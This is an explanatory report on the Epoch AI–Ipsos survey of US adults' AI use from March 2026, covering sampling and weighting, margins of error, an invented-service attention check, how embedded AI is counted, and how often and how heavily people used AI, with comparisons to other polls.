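# How often, how deeply and for what Americans used AI in the Epoch AI–Ipsos survey released in April 2026

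## The survey and how to read its percentages

In early March 2026, the polling company Ipsos asked 2,021 American adults which AI services they had used in the past week, on how many days, and how much on the day they used AI most. It also asked those with jobs whether they had used AI for work. Ipsos ran the survey with Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, chips, data centers and companies. Half of the adults had used a consumer AI service such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot or Claude. Of these users, 62% did only one or two quick tasks with AI on the day they used it most, while 6% used it repeatedly or relied on it heavily all day.

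The 62% and the 6% are percentages of AI users, the people who reported using at least one AI service in the past week, not of all Americans. Some retellings of the survey have applied its percentages to the wrong group. For example, the claim that one in twelve workers uses AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) presents a share of AI users as a share of workers.

### A panel recruited by mail

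Ipsos, one of the world's largest polling and market research companies, surveyed members of KnowledgePanel, its standing panel of Americans who answer surveys online. The panel has about 60,000 members in about 52,000 households, according to *Evaluating the representativity of KnowledgePanel* (2026), a conference talk by Coopersmith, Tyson and other Ipsos staff.

Pollsters call such a panel probability-based because the households invited to join are chosen at random. Ipsos draws their addresses from the US Postal Service's file of residential addresses, as described in its *KnowledgePanel Sample Representativeness & Related Topics* (2025). It writes to those households, offers a dollar as an incentive, and telephones some that do not reply. It gives households without internet access a tablet and a data plan. This matters more than usual in a survey about AI, because people who are offline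 are presumably among the least likely to use ChatGPT, and a poll that never reached them would overstate use.

In an opt-in poll, by contrast, people find the survey through a social media ad or a website that pays for completed surveys, or they sign themselves up. In 2021 the Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples and checked the answers against 28 figures from government surveys and records. Pew's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports that the probability-based panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Pew traced much of the opt-in error to people who say yes to nearly everything. About 8% of adults in the opt-in samples answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the probability-based panels. The March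 survey has nine consecutive questions that begin "Have you ever used an AI service for", and such respondents would have inflated the results for all of them.

Ipsos also cites 2011 research that found members of opt-in panels were more likely than the general public to describe themselves as early adopters of new products. Ipsos has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells an alternative to opt-in panels, but a tilt toward early adopters would be among the most serious biases in a survey of AI use.

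Even with random recruitment, the sample can be skewed, because the pollster knows how likely each address was to be drawn but not how likely its residents were to join. All three probability-based panels in Pew Research Center's test overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points because politically engaged people were overrepresented on them. Coopersmith and colleagues put KnowledgePanel's average error in 2025 at 2.1 to 2.4 points, depending on how they sampled and weighted. Their benchmarks covered subjects such as housing, cars, health insurance and volunteering, but not AI use, so the panel's error on AI use could be larger or smaller.

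### How Ipsos drew and weighted the sample

For each survey, Ipsos first weights the whole panel to match the US population. It then uses those weights as selection probabilities, so that members of underrepresented groups have a better chance of being picked. After the interviews, it weights the answers to correct for differences in who replied. If too few young men respond, each young man who responded counts for a little more than one person.

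In March the second round of weighting covered gender by age, race and ethnicity, education, census region, metropolitan or non-metropolitan residence, household income, party identification and 2024 vote choice. The demographic targets came from the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey. The party targets came from a 2025 Pew reference survey, and Ipsos adjusted them for shifts since then. Vote choice included a "did not vote" category, which should help correct for the surplus of engaged citizens that Pew found.

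Coopersmith and colleagues concluded that Ipsos could either use a finer, five-level measure of party identification or add vote choice without increasing bias, but that doing both might increase it. Ipsos did both in its March weighting. But every combination that Coopersmith and colleagues tried fell within about a quarter of a point of the others, so any increase in bias is probably small.

Ipsos conducted the survey only in English. Weighting raises the Hispanic share of the sample to match the population, but the survey still leaves out people who would have needed a Spanish questionnaire, and they may use AI differently.

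### Publication and dates

Epoch AI published the first results on 9 April 2026 in *AI is a common workplace tool*. On 13 April, Ipsos published a press release, *Half of Americans report using AI services*, and a topline, the document that lists the wording of each question, the group that answered it and the overall result.

These documents give three different date ranges for the interviews. Epoch AI gives 3–5 March. Ipsos (2026) gives 3–6 March on the first page of the April topline but 3–6 April in the methodology note at the back. Ipsos also used the April dates in the press release at first.

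The March dates are correct. A separate round of the survey ran on 3–5 April, but Epoch AI lists 1,020 respondents for that round, whereas the note with the April dates describes a sample of 2,021. Ipsos has since corrected both the press release and the topline, and the version that Ipsos (2026) re-posted in June gives 3–6 March throughout, with the same results. It is still unclear whether the last interviews took place on 5 or 6 March, but this does not affect anything the survey measured.

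### Four groups inside one another

Ipsos did not put every question to everyone. The group whose answers a percentage describes is its base, and the main bases in March sit inside one another:

| Base | Respondents | What Ipsos asked them |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | 2,021 | Which AI services they had used in the past week; which paid subscriptions they had |
| AI users | 1,032 | Days of use, use on the busiest day, tasks, ways of interacting, usage limits |
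| Employed AI users | 719 | Whether they used AI for work or personal purposes; whether it had changed their tasks at work |
| Employed AI users who used AI for work | 373 | Who paid for or provided the AI they used at work |

The counts are unweighted, which is why AI users make up 51% of the respondents but 50% of adults in the published result. The 373 people in the last row said they had used AI mostly for work or about equally for work and personal purposes. This group excludes people who used it mostly for personal purposes, even if they occasionally used it for a work email.

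To turn a share of AI users into a share of adults, multiply it by the share of adults who are AI users. For the 6% who used AI heavily on their busiest day:

$$0.06 \times 0.50 = 0.03$$

So about 3% of American adults were heavy users in this sense. By the same calculation, the 16% of AI users who used AI on six or seven days of the week were 8% of adults. That agrees with the March figure in Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, an Epoch AI analysis that puts the share at 19% by August.

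Several questions begin "Have you ever", but Ipsos asked them only of people who had used AI in the past week, so the answers leave out anyone who had used it only before then. When 80% of AI users say they have used AI to look something up, that converts to at least 40% of all adults, and the true share is probably higher.

Percentages of the 719 respondents describe workers who already use AI, a group bound to look more advanced than the workforce as a whole. These percentages can't be converted to shares of all workers because the Ipsos topline doesn't give the number of employed people in the whole sample, including those who had not used AI.

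Two correct figures can also look contradictory when they are percentages of different groups. Ipsos reports that 20% of employed AI users said AI now does tasks they used to do themselves. Epoch AI reports 27% for the same question, but counts only people who used AI at least as much for work as for personal purposes.

### Sampling error

A different random sample of 2,021 adults would have given slightly different answers. Ipsos gives a margin of error of plus or minus 2.2 percentage points for the full sample, so the estimate that 50% of adults used AI has a range of about 48% to 52%. The margin is set at the 95% confidence level, which means that if Ipsos repeated the survey many times with the same method, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure.

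Weighting makes a sample slightly less precise than its size suggests, because some people's answers count for more than others'. The design effect, which measures this loss, was very low in March at 1.02, so results from the 2,021 weighted respondents are about as precise as those from a sample of 1,981 unweighted ones.

Smaller bases have wider margins of error. Ipsos does not report these margins, but if the same design effect applies, they are about 3.1 points for the 1,032 AI users, 3.7 for the base of 719 and 5.1 for the base of 373. These margins are for results near 50%. Margins are narrower for results near 0% or 100%, where the usual plus-or-minus formula becomes unreliable. For example, if none of 40 respondents chose an answer, the formula gives a range from 0% to 0%, even though some people in the country might choose it.

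Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), the page with the data from this survey, uses a method that avoids this, the Wilson score interval. Epoch AI switched to it in August 2026, because its earlier intervals could go below zero or have no width at all for small groups. Slightly rearranged, the formula is

$$\frac{mp + z^2/2}{m + z^2} \pm \frac{z}{m + z^2}\sqrt{mp(1-p) + z^2/4}$$

Here $p$ is the weighted share in the survey and $z$ is 1.645, the value for 90% confidence. The effective sample size, $m$, is the number of equally weighted respondents who would give the same precision. Epoch AI computes it from the weights of the respondents, $w_1$ to $w_k$:

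$$m = \frac{(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k)^2}{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_k^2}$$

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is just the number of respondents. With two respondents, one weighted 1 and the other 3, it is (1 + 3)² / (1² + 3²) = 16/10, or 1.6 people.

In the survey, 6% of AI users used AI heavily. With a design effect of 1.02, the 1,032 AI users have an effective sample size of about 1,012. The part of the formula before the plus-or-minus sign is then 0.06117 and the part after it is 0.01232, which gives a range of 4.9% to 7.3% of AI users, or roughly 2.4% to 3.7% of all adults. For the answer that none of 40 people chose, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 6.3%, which is much more believable than an estimate of exactly zero.

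Epoch AI's intervals are not directly comparable with Ipsos's margin of error because Epoch AI uses a 90% confidence level and Ipsos uses 95%. For the same data, a 90% interval is about a sixth narrower, so Ipsos's 2.2-point margin would be 1.8 points at the 90% level.

All of this describes only random sampling error. Epoch AI also warns that people who do not respond may differ from those who do in ways the weights miss, and that respondents may misremember or misclassify what they did. Someone who read an AI-written answer above their Google results might or might not count that as using an AI service. More interviews would narrow the interval but would not fix this problem, because the additional respondents would be confused in the same way. Epoch AI's October 2026 survey opened by defining "AI service" for respondents, but the questionnaire printed in the March topline has no such explanation.

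### The service that does not exist

Epoch AI included an invented product, "Clarity AI", in the list of AI services to catch respondents who click through a survey without reading it. The topline lists it below DeepSeek, with less than 0.5% of adults, and does not identify it as invented, so a reader could easily mistake it for an obscure competitor.

Clarity AI is the invented option. The name goes back to an earlier questionnaire, Blue Rose Research's *Broad AI usage questions with June 2025 pulse point*, which lists "Clarity by Axiom AI" with the note "something fake". The same name appears in Epoch AI's *Polling the Public on AI Usage*, which contains the questions for a poll in late 2025. For the March survey, Epoch AI confirms that Clarity AI is fictitious and says that it excludes anyone who selected it or reported having a subscription to it.

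That removes 25 people, or 1.2% of the sample. All 25 claimed to have a Clarity AI subscription, so anyone who claimed to have used the service must have claimed a subscription too. Seven of them reached the question about their monthly bill for it. The 1.2% is in line with the 1% to 2% of habitual yes-sayers that Pew found on probability-based panels. But it is a minimum for careless respondents, since one who ticked only ChatGPT, or who ticked "I have not used an AI service" to finish sooner, would pass the test.

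The 25 people who claimed to subscribe to a nonexistent product are also the most likely reason Epoch AI and Ipsos report slightly different results. Ipsos kept all 2,021 respondents in its topline, while Epoch AI left the 25 out. Epoch AI reports that 62.5% of AI users did one or two quick tasks on their busiest day, and Ipsos reports 62%. For AI agents, the figures are 8% and 9%. The 25 probably exaggerated in other answers too, so excluding them should make AI use look lighter and agents rarer, which is consistent with both differences.

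The explanation also fits the size of the gaps. If about a dozen of the 25 respondents had claimed to use agents, removing all 25 would lower the share from 9% to 8%. On the busiest-day question, removing them could shift the result by up to a point and a half, more than enough to explain the gap. Part of that gap may also be rounding, since Ipsos prints whole numbers and would show 62.4% as 62%. Neither organization has published the 25 respondents' answers, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

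### The polls before and after

Epoch AI's first poll on AI use, *Polling on AI usage* (2025), was an online survey of 5,660 adults that Blue Rose Research ran from 25 November to 3 December 2025. After the survey of 3–5 March 2026, Epoch AI and Ipsos ran two more rounds, or waves, on 13–15 March (2,028 adults) and 3–5 April (1,020). They surveyed 1,106 employed adults on 10–19 July for Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) and polled adults again in August. On 9–11 October they began a monthly tracker with 2,015 adults, published in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026).

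Comparisons across these polls can mislead. In the Blue Rose poll, 3,382 of the 5,660 respondents (60%) had used an AI service in the past week, while three months later Ipsos found 50%. It is very unlikely that a sixth of AI users stopped using it over the winter. Blue Rose weighted its results to represent registered voters, Ipsos weighted to all adults, and the two companies found their respondents in different ways. The surveys with Ipsos are easier to compare because they share a panel, but their questions have changed. Since October, Epoch AI has asked about the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week", and the top answer for days of use is now "5 or more", so the results no longer distinguish people who use AI on six or seven days from those who use it on five.

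## Who counted as an AI user

Ipsos identified AI users with one question, which it asked all 2,021 adults: "Which of the following AI services have you used in the past week?" Anyone who selected at least one service went on to the questions about days, tasks and heavy use.

OpenAI's ChatGPT was the most used service, at 31% of adults, followed by Google Gemini (21%), Microsoft Copilot (11%), Meta AI (8%), xAI's Grok (5%) and Anthropic's Claude (3%). Another 2% had used Perplexity, an AI search engine, and 1% each had used Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Some other service was used by 2%, while 49% had used none and 1% skipped the question. The shares for the services add up to 85%, and 50% of adults had used at least one, so the average AI user selected about 1.7 services.

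The questionnaire did not define "AI service", so respondents had only these names to go by. That is rarely a problem for ChatGPT or Claude, which people mostly use by opening them directly. Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI are more ambiguous, because each name covers both a chatbot and features inside products people already had, such as Google Search, Word or WhatsApp. AI built into another product is called embedded AI, and whether its users count as AI users affects nearly every other figure in the survey.

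### How people reached Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI

Epoch AI added follow-up questions for the services that come bundled with other products. People who had ticked Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok or Perplexity saw a list of ways to reach that service and could choose more than one. Too few people answered about Grok and Perplexity for Ipsos to publish the results. The other three came out like this:

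| How they reached it | Gemini | Copilot | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened its website or app and typed into a chat | 39% | 42% | 21% |
| Saw an AI-generated summary or answer while searching | 47% | 23% | 40% |
| Used it inside another of the company's products | 32% | 61% | 55% |
| Not sure | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| Respondents | 264 | 184 | 132 |

For Copilot, the other products were Microsoft's, such as Word, Excel and Teams. For Meta AI, they were WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. Only about four in ten Gemini and Copilot users, and two in ten Meta AI users, had opened the chatbot itself.

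At least 21% and at most 47% of the Gemini users had only seen a Gemini summary above their Google results. The table does not give the exact share. At most 71% (39% plus 32%) had opened the chatbot or used Gemini inside another product, so at least 29% had done neither. At most 8% chose "not sure" or "other", which leaves at least 21% who had only seen a summary.

Epoch AI describes the follow-up as a way to verify people's answers, but it doesn't seem to have removed anyone from the count of AI users. The 50% of adults counted as users, the 49% who had used no AI and the 1% who skipped the question add up to the whole sample. The 1,032 AI users would therefore include someone who ticked Gemini but whose only AI use in the past week was reading a Google summary.

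### Too few answers about Gemini

If 21% of 2,021 adults had used Gemini, about 424 people should have answered the Gemini follow-up, but only 264 did. The questionnaire contains no explanation for the gap, and the topline that Ipsos re-posted in June has the same number.

Weighting cannot explain the gap. For 264 people to make up 21% of the weighted sample, they would need an average weight of about 1.6. Weights that uneven would produce a design effect of at least 1.05, but Ipsos reports 1.02.

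The Copilot follow-up has 184 respondents, but 11% of the sample would be about 222. The Meta AI follow-up has 132 instead of about 162. For Grok and Perplexity, the least popular of the five services, the numbers match, allowing for rounding. This pattern would arise if people who used several of these services got a follow-up about only one of them, usually the less common one. Pollsters sometimes do this to keep a questionnaire short, but the topline mentions no such rule, so this explanation is only a guess.

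If the guess is right, most of the 264 used Gemini but not Copilot or Meta AI, and they may have reached Gemini in different ways from the 160 or so missing users. Even if the 264 were a random sample of Gemini users, the 47% would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

### Borderline cases

The survey's count of AI users depends on what people recognize as an AI service as well as on what they do. Someone who asked Copilot to rewrite a paragraph in Word counts as a user if they ticked Copilot, but someone who did the same thing and thought of it as a feature of Word could truthfully have ticked nothing.

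Most people who read AI search summaries probably did not think of themselves as having used Gemini. In February 2026, 60% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. In the March survey, 21% of adults ticked Gemini and about half of those who answered the follow-up question mentioned a summary, which comes to roughly 10% of adults. Pew asked whether people ever read summaries, while Ipsos asked about one week and one company's search engine, but these differences probably don't fully explain such a large gap.

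Surveys that rely on people's own reports cannot count those who used AI without knowing it. The closest thing to an estimate is a Pew Research Center finding that 10% of adults were not sure whether they read AI summaries. That figure leaves out people who read them but said they did not.

Someone who last used ChatGPT two weeks before the interview does not count, however much they used it then. Surveys that ask about a longer period would count this person, and they tend to find more users. The polling company Verasight ran its *2025 August AI Survey* (2025) in early September and found that 59% of adults had asked an AI chatbot a question in the past month. That is nine points above the March figure, even though Verasight's survey took place six months earlier. The Census Bureau found 57% in June 2025, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026), but it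 counted everyone in a household where someone had used AI in the past two months, including people who had never used it themselves.

With the broadest time window, anyone who has ever used AI counts as a user. In November 2025, 38% of adults told the research organization NORC (2026) that they had never used AI for personal activities, so about 62% had.

### How the definition changes measured intensity

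A wider definition of "AI user" adds mostly light users, so it raises the number of users but lowers their average use.

In a group of 100 adults matching the March results, 50 would be AI users. On their busiest day, 31 of them did only one or two quick tasks, 16 used AI a moderate amount and 3 used it a lot. If ten of the light users had only read search summaries and Ipsos had left them out, there would be 40 AI users. The share of light users would fall from 62% to about 53%, and the share of heavy users would rise from 6% to 7.5%. Ten is about the highest number consistent with the follow-up answers, and it assumes that none of the ten also used ChatGPT or another service.

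If the survey had instead counted another 20 adults who read summaries but ticked nothing, there would be 70 AI users, about 73% of them light users and 4% heavy users. In all three versions, 3 of the 100 adults used AI heavily. Shares of all adults are therefore safer to compare across surveys than shares of users, at least for heavy use.

Pew Research Center used a wide and a narrow definition of AI use in the same questionnaire, and the wide one produced nearly twice the figure. In that survey, 66% of adults said they "interact with" AI several times a week or more, while 34% said they used a chatbot that often.

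### The share of adults who use AI, across surveys

The figures closest to the March survey in method come from a tracking service run by Edison Research at SSRS, a market research group that also draws on a probability-based panel. The service measures whether people have used at least one of the major AI platforms in the last week (Edison Research at SSRS, 2026). The group's *AI Usage in America* (2026) compares rounds from February and May.

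In the poll that Epoch AI ran with Blue Rose Research in late 2025, 60% of respondents had used an AI service, before weighting. According to the news site Aigazine, the published share who had used none was about 45%, so roughly 55% had used at least one after weighting.

| Survey | Interviews | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 3–8 September 2025 | Asked an AI chatbot a question in the past month | 59% |
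| NORC | 7–9 November 2025 | Any answer but "never" to "How often do you use AI for personal activities in your everyday life?" | about 62% |
| Epoch AI with Blue Rose Research | 25 November–3 December 2025 | "Which of these AI services have you used over the past 7 days?" | about 55% of registered voters |
| Edison Research at SSRS | 5–9 February 2026 | At least one major AI platform in the last week | 52% |
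| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" | 49% |
| Ipsos with Epoch AI | 3–6 March 2026 | "Which of the following AI services have you used in the past week?" | 50% |
| Edison Research at SSRS | 14–18 May 2026 | As in February, with Meta AI added to the list | 65% |

Pew's 49% measures something different from the figures in the other two surveys from February and March 2026, although all three are similar. Pew's figure includes the 15% of adults who use chatbots less often than several times a week, some of whom would not have used one in a given week. Pew's results therefore put the share using a chatbot in a typical week between 34% and 49%. The March survey's 50% is just above that range, probably because people could tick Gemini or Copilot without having used a chatbot.

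The results for individual services suggest the same thing. Pew Research Center found that 44% of adults ever use ChatGPT, while 31% in the March survey had used it in the past week. That is a normal gap between occasional use and use in a given week. For Gemini, the figures are 24% and 21%. Either people who use the Gemini chatbot do so unusually regularly, or the March figure includes many who only encountered Gemini in Google Search.

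The apparent fall from about 55% in the Blue Rose poll to 50% in March is more likely to come from the difference between registered voters and all adults than from wording. Wording probably had little effect, since both polls asked about AI use over a week and listed services by name.

### Wording or growth

The rise from 52% in February to 65% in May is the best evidence of growth, because the panel and the basic measure stayed the same. Each round had about 1,000 respondents, and the trade publication PPC Land (2026) reports a 3.6-point margin of error for May, so chance alone cannot explain the 13-point rise.

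However, the list changed between the two rounds. Edison added Meta AI on 10 March, and 14% of adults reported using it in May. Anyone who used only Meta AI would have counted as a non-user in February and a user in May. The number of such people is unclear, but they are probably a small part of the 14%, since AI users in the May round had used about two services each.

Gemini grew fastest, from 25% to 38%. Some of the increase could come from more people recognizing that they were using it. PPC Land points out that a person who encounters Gemini once through a Google result may report using it that week. If more people learned in the spring that the summaries above their search results come from Gemini, its share would have risen even if nobody's habits had changed.

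That explanation does not apply to ChatGPT or Claude, which Epoch AI does not treat as bundled services. In Edison's surveys, ChatGPT rose from 36% to 43% and Claude from 4% to 9%. Both increases are larger than sampling error would produce, so at least part of the growth is real.

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center also found 65% in May, with the same shares for ChatGPT and Gemini as Edison. But the interviews for both surveys took place on the same five days, and the two may well share respondents. If they do, the second 65% is not independent confirmation of the first.

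Epoch AI (2026) compared the use of each service on the Ipsos panel across two rounds in March and one in April. The share of adults using Claude rose from 3.0% in early March to 4.4% in mid-March and was 4.3% in April. Claude was the only service with a statistically significant upward trend, and it was barely significant (p = 0.045 on a one-sided test). One such result among ten services could easily occur by chance, and Epoch AI notes that the trend is no longer significant after correcting for the number of services tested. If there was a general surge in the spring, most of it came after early April.

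Edelman found that near-daily use more than doubled between March and August, which fits that timing. Recognition could have contributed here too, because someone who searches Google every day becomes a near-daily user once they start counting the summaries as AI use.

The monthly tracker that began in October 2026 should make this clearer, because its core questions will stay the same in every round. Comparisons with March will remain difficult, partly because Epoch AI added a definition of "AI service" in October that could change answers in either direction. The definition covers consumer-facing generative AI products and includes Gemini as an example. Someone who had only read a Google summary might decide that this did not count, or might see the name Gemini and answer yes.

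## How many days a week people used AI

Someone who asked ChatGPT a single question counts as an AI user, and so does someone who used it every day of the week. Ipsos therefore asked the 1,032 AI users, "In the last week, about how many days did you use an AI service?" This question measured frequency. The next question measured depth, or how much people used AI on a given day. Someone who asks for a dinner recipe every evening uses AI often but lightly, while someone who spends a Sunday rewriting a résumé and cover letters with Claude may use it heavily but only on that day.

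| Days of use in the last week | Share of AI users | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| One | 34% | 17% |
| Two to five | 49% | 25% |
| Six or seven | 16% | 8% |
| None, or skipped the first question | – | 50% |

About two-thirds of AI users used AI on at least two days a week. A third used it on only one day, and they outnumbered near-daily users by two to one. Ipsos wrote in its press release that AI users engage with these tools "multiple times per week", but that was not true of the one-day users.

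### Inside the middle group

The group that used AI on two to five days is the largest and the least informative, because it includes both people who used AI on only two days and people who used it every day from Monday to Friday. Someone who uses AI only at a weekday job can't count as a near-daily user, even if they use it every workday.

The width of this group also makes it impossible to calculate the average number of days. The lowest possible average assumes that everyone in the middle group used AI on two days and everyone in the top group on six. The highest assumes five days and seven:

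$$(0.34 \times 1) + (0.49 \times 2) + (0.16 \times 6) = 2.28$$

$$(0.34 \times 1) + (0.49 \times 5) + (0.16 \times 7) = 3.91$$

The average AI user therefore used AI on somewhere between 2.3 and 3.9 days. About 90% of that uncertainty comes from the middle group.

These limits also give a rough estimate of how many people used AI on any one day. Half of adults were AI users, so the average adult used AI on 1.1 to 2.0 days out of seven. On an average day that week, between 16% and 28% of adults used AI. That is at least twice the 8% who used it nearly every day, because many people who used AI one day did not use it the next. Near-daily users accounted for between a quarter and just under half of all days of AI use, added up across adults.

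### Daily use in other surveys

Other polls from the same months found far more daily users. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) found that 24% of adults used chatbots at least once a day in February. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 adult citizens on 1–5 April, found that 21% used AI tools at least once a day, including 11% who used them several times a day. YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel and reports a margin of error of 3.9 points, so its figure is less precise than Pew's.

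It would be natural to suspect the samples, but the three surveys agree almost exactly on how many people use AI more than once a week:

| Survey | More than once a week | Daily |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 34% | 24% |
| Ipsos with Epoch AI, March 2026 | 33% (two or more days) | 8% (six or seven days) |
| YouGov, April 2026 | 32% | 21% |

The surveys differ only in how many of the regular users in the middle column use AI daily, which suggests that the difference comes from the questions asked. If Ipsos had reached people who were less keen on AI, its figure in that column should be lower too.

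Pew and YouGov asked how often people use AI. Most people answer such questions by describing a normal week, leaving out weeks when they were ill or traveling. Ipsos asked about a particular week. For most answers, the unusual weeks should roughly cancel out, with some people using AI more than they normally do and others less. They can't cancel out at the top of the scale, because someone who normally uses AI seven days a week can use it on fewer days but not on more.

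"Daily" is also a looser standard than six days out of seven. In Pew's survey, people who use a chatbot every working day had to choose between "about once a day" and "several times a week", and many would reasonably pick the first. In February, 13% of employees told Gallup that they use AI daily at work, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026), and for most of them "daily" presumably also means five days a week.

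To explain the whole gap between the March figure of 8% and Pew's 24%, people who use AI five days a week but think of themselves as daily users would have to make up another 16% of adults. That is about two-thirds of the 25% who used AI on two to five days. Such a large share is possible but seems high, and some of Pew's and YouGov's daily users probably use AI less often than they think.

Asking people how often they use AI is therefore more likely to overstate daily use than asking them to count the days they used it. Counting days can understate use, because people easily forget a quick question they asked an AI several days earlier. The true share of adults who used AI on six or seven days a week in early March was probably somewhat above 8% but well below 24%.

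Pew's daily figure, like its weekly one, roughly doubles when the question covers AI in general. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 51% of adults said they interact with "artificial intelligence" about once a day or more. Pew asked for "just your impression", and respondents could count anything they believed to be AI, including a social media feed or a doorbell camera.

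### The rise from 8% to 19%

By Epoch AI's own measure, the share of US adults using AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August (Edelman, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*). Edison Research at SSRS (2026) equates 65% of adults with 175.5 million people, which implies about 270 million adults. On that basis, the number of near-daily users grew from about 22 million to about 51 million.

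The 19% does not come from the July survey of employed adults, which Ipsos (2026) published as *Epoch AI/Ipsos August 2026 poll*.

The increase is too large for sampling error to explain. Epoch AI's formula gives a 90% range of 7.1% to 9.1% of adults for the March sample of 2,021. If the August sample was the size of the smallest spring round, which had 1,020 respondents, the range around 19% would be 17.0% to 21.1%. Even with 500 respondents, it would be 16.3% to 22.1%, still far above the March range.

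Careless respondents don't explain it either. If a group as large as the one Epoch AI removed in March had stayed in the August data, and all of them had claimed near-daily use, they would have added only about one point.

Growth in the number of AI users also can't explain the rise on its own. In March, 16% of AI users were near-daily users. If that proportion had stayed the same, near-daily users would have made up at most 16% of adults in August, even if every adult had become an AI user. Some existing users must have begun using AI on more days, or new users must have been more likely to use it near-daily than users in March were.

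The actual shift among users was probably much larger. If 65% of adults were weekly users in August, as Edison found in May, the 19% of adults who used AI nearly every day would be 29% of users. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* implies a slightly higher figure. It found in August that 60.8% of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI at all. If the weekly share among all adults was no higher than that, at least 31% of users used AI nearly every day, about double the proportion in March.

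### How much of the rise is real

A change in the answer options was not the main cause. Epoch AI calculated the share using AI on six or more days, which required the August survey to separate six days from five, as the March survey did.

The surrounding questions could matter more. In the March topline, the days question comes right after the follow-ups about Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI, which list AI summaries in search results as one way of using these services. Someone who had just read that list may have counted days when they only saw a summary. If the August questionnaire had no such list, people would have had less reason to count those days, and the reported rise would understate the real one. If it had more such reminders, the reported rise would be too large.

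Memory errors affect the estimated level of use more than the trend. Because the question includes the word "about", people can answer with an estimate, and a person who used AI on four or five days might well choose "Nearly every day" because it sounds right. But people would have made this mistake in March as well as in August. The season, if anything, would have lowered use in August, when students are on break and many office workers take vacations.

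The hardest explanation to dismiss is still that some people who search every day may have started counting search summaries as AI use.

Other surveys also show daily use rising, but more slowly. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults using AI daily for personal activities rose from 14% in April 2025 to 19% in August and 21% in November, or about one point a month. The share who told Pew Research Center that they interact with AI at least once a day rose from 40% in August 2024 to 46% in June 2025 and 51% in February 2026, or about 0.6 points a month. Epoch AI's figure rose by more than two points a month.

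Both of those series end before the spring of 2026, when Edison found weekly use growing quickly, so they don't rule out a sudden acceleration. In May, Rainie and Anderson found that 18% of adults felt AI already heavily influenced their daily routine. Although they asked a different question, their result makes 19% near-daily use by August easier to believe. Most of the increase is probably real, but some of it probably comes from people becoming more aware of AI in products they already used.

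### Why Ipsos also found frequent use flat

Ipsos appears to contradict this in its Consumer Tracker, a separate series of surveys about culture and the economy. *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America* (Ipsos, 2026) describes frequent use as flat since November 2025. Ipsos counted people as frequent users if they said they used AI tools "often" or "sometimes", and just under six in ten said so in both surveys.

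But the share answering "often" rose from 17% to 24%. The combined figure hardly moved, so the share answering "sometimes" must have fallen by about the same amount. Someone who went from using AI three days a week to six might switch from "sometimes" to "often", which would add to Epoch AI's count of near-daily users without changing the combined figure. The flat combined figure is therefore compatible with the rise that Edelman reports.

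The share answering "never" fell from 26% to 17%, but Ipsos had added tools such as Copilot and Gemini to the examples in the question. Some people who answered "never" in November may have been using these tools without thinking of them as AI. The November figures cover only people who had said they were familiar with AI tools, so they aren't shares of all adults.

### The new scale in October

In the monthly tracker that Epoch AI began in October 2026, the top answer is "5 or more days", which includes people who use AI Monday to Friday but not on weekends. The March scale put them in the middle group, so the top group would have grown in October even if nobody had changed their behavior.

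The March results can't be regrouped to match, because respondents chose a range and the downloadable data don't show who used AI on exactly five days. The share of adults who used AI on five or more days in March could be anywhere from 8%, if nobody in the middle group used it on exactly five days, to 33%, if everyone in that group did. An October result of 25%, for example, could therefore be higher or lower than the March share.

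One limited comparison is still possible. Everyone who uses AI on six or seven days a week also uses it on five or more, so the October figure is an upper limit on near-daily use. If that figure were clearly below 19% of adults, either near-daily use had fallen since August or the new questionnaire had lowered the answers. If it were above 19%, near-daily use could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

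The October wording, "past 7 days", is also clearer than "last week", which a person interviewed on a Tuesday could take to mean the calendar week that ended on Saturday or Sunday. The October questions were part of an omnibus, a survey that combines questions from several clients, so respondents may have just answered questions on an unrelated topic.

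## How much people used AI on their busiest day

Ipsos followed the question about days with one about depth. "On the day you used an AI service the most last week," Ipsos asked the 1,032 AI users, "how much did you use it?" They could choose from three answers, each with a short explanation:

| Answer | Explanation in the questionnaire | Share of AI users | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
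| A little | "Used for one or two quick tasks" | 62.5% | 31% |
| A moderate amount | "Used multiple times during the day" | 32% | 16% |
| A lot | "Used repeatedly or relied on it heavily throughout the day" | 6% | 3% |

Epoch AI puts light users at 62.5% of AI users, and Ipsos gives 62%. About half of adults were not AI users, so about 81% of all adults either used no AI that week or never did more than one or two quick tasks in a day. If there are about 270 million adults, some 84 million were light users and 8 million heavy users.

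Heavy users made up 6% of AI users, or 3% of all respondents. *AI has replaced work for 20% of full-time employees in the U.S*, NBC News Clone's repost of NBC's 9 April story, incorrectly describes them as "roughly 6% of respondents" when contrasting them with the 62.5%.

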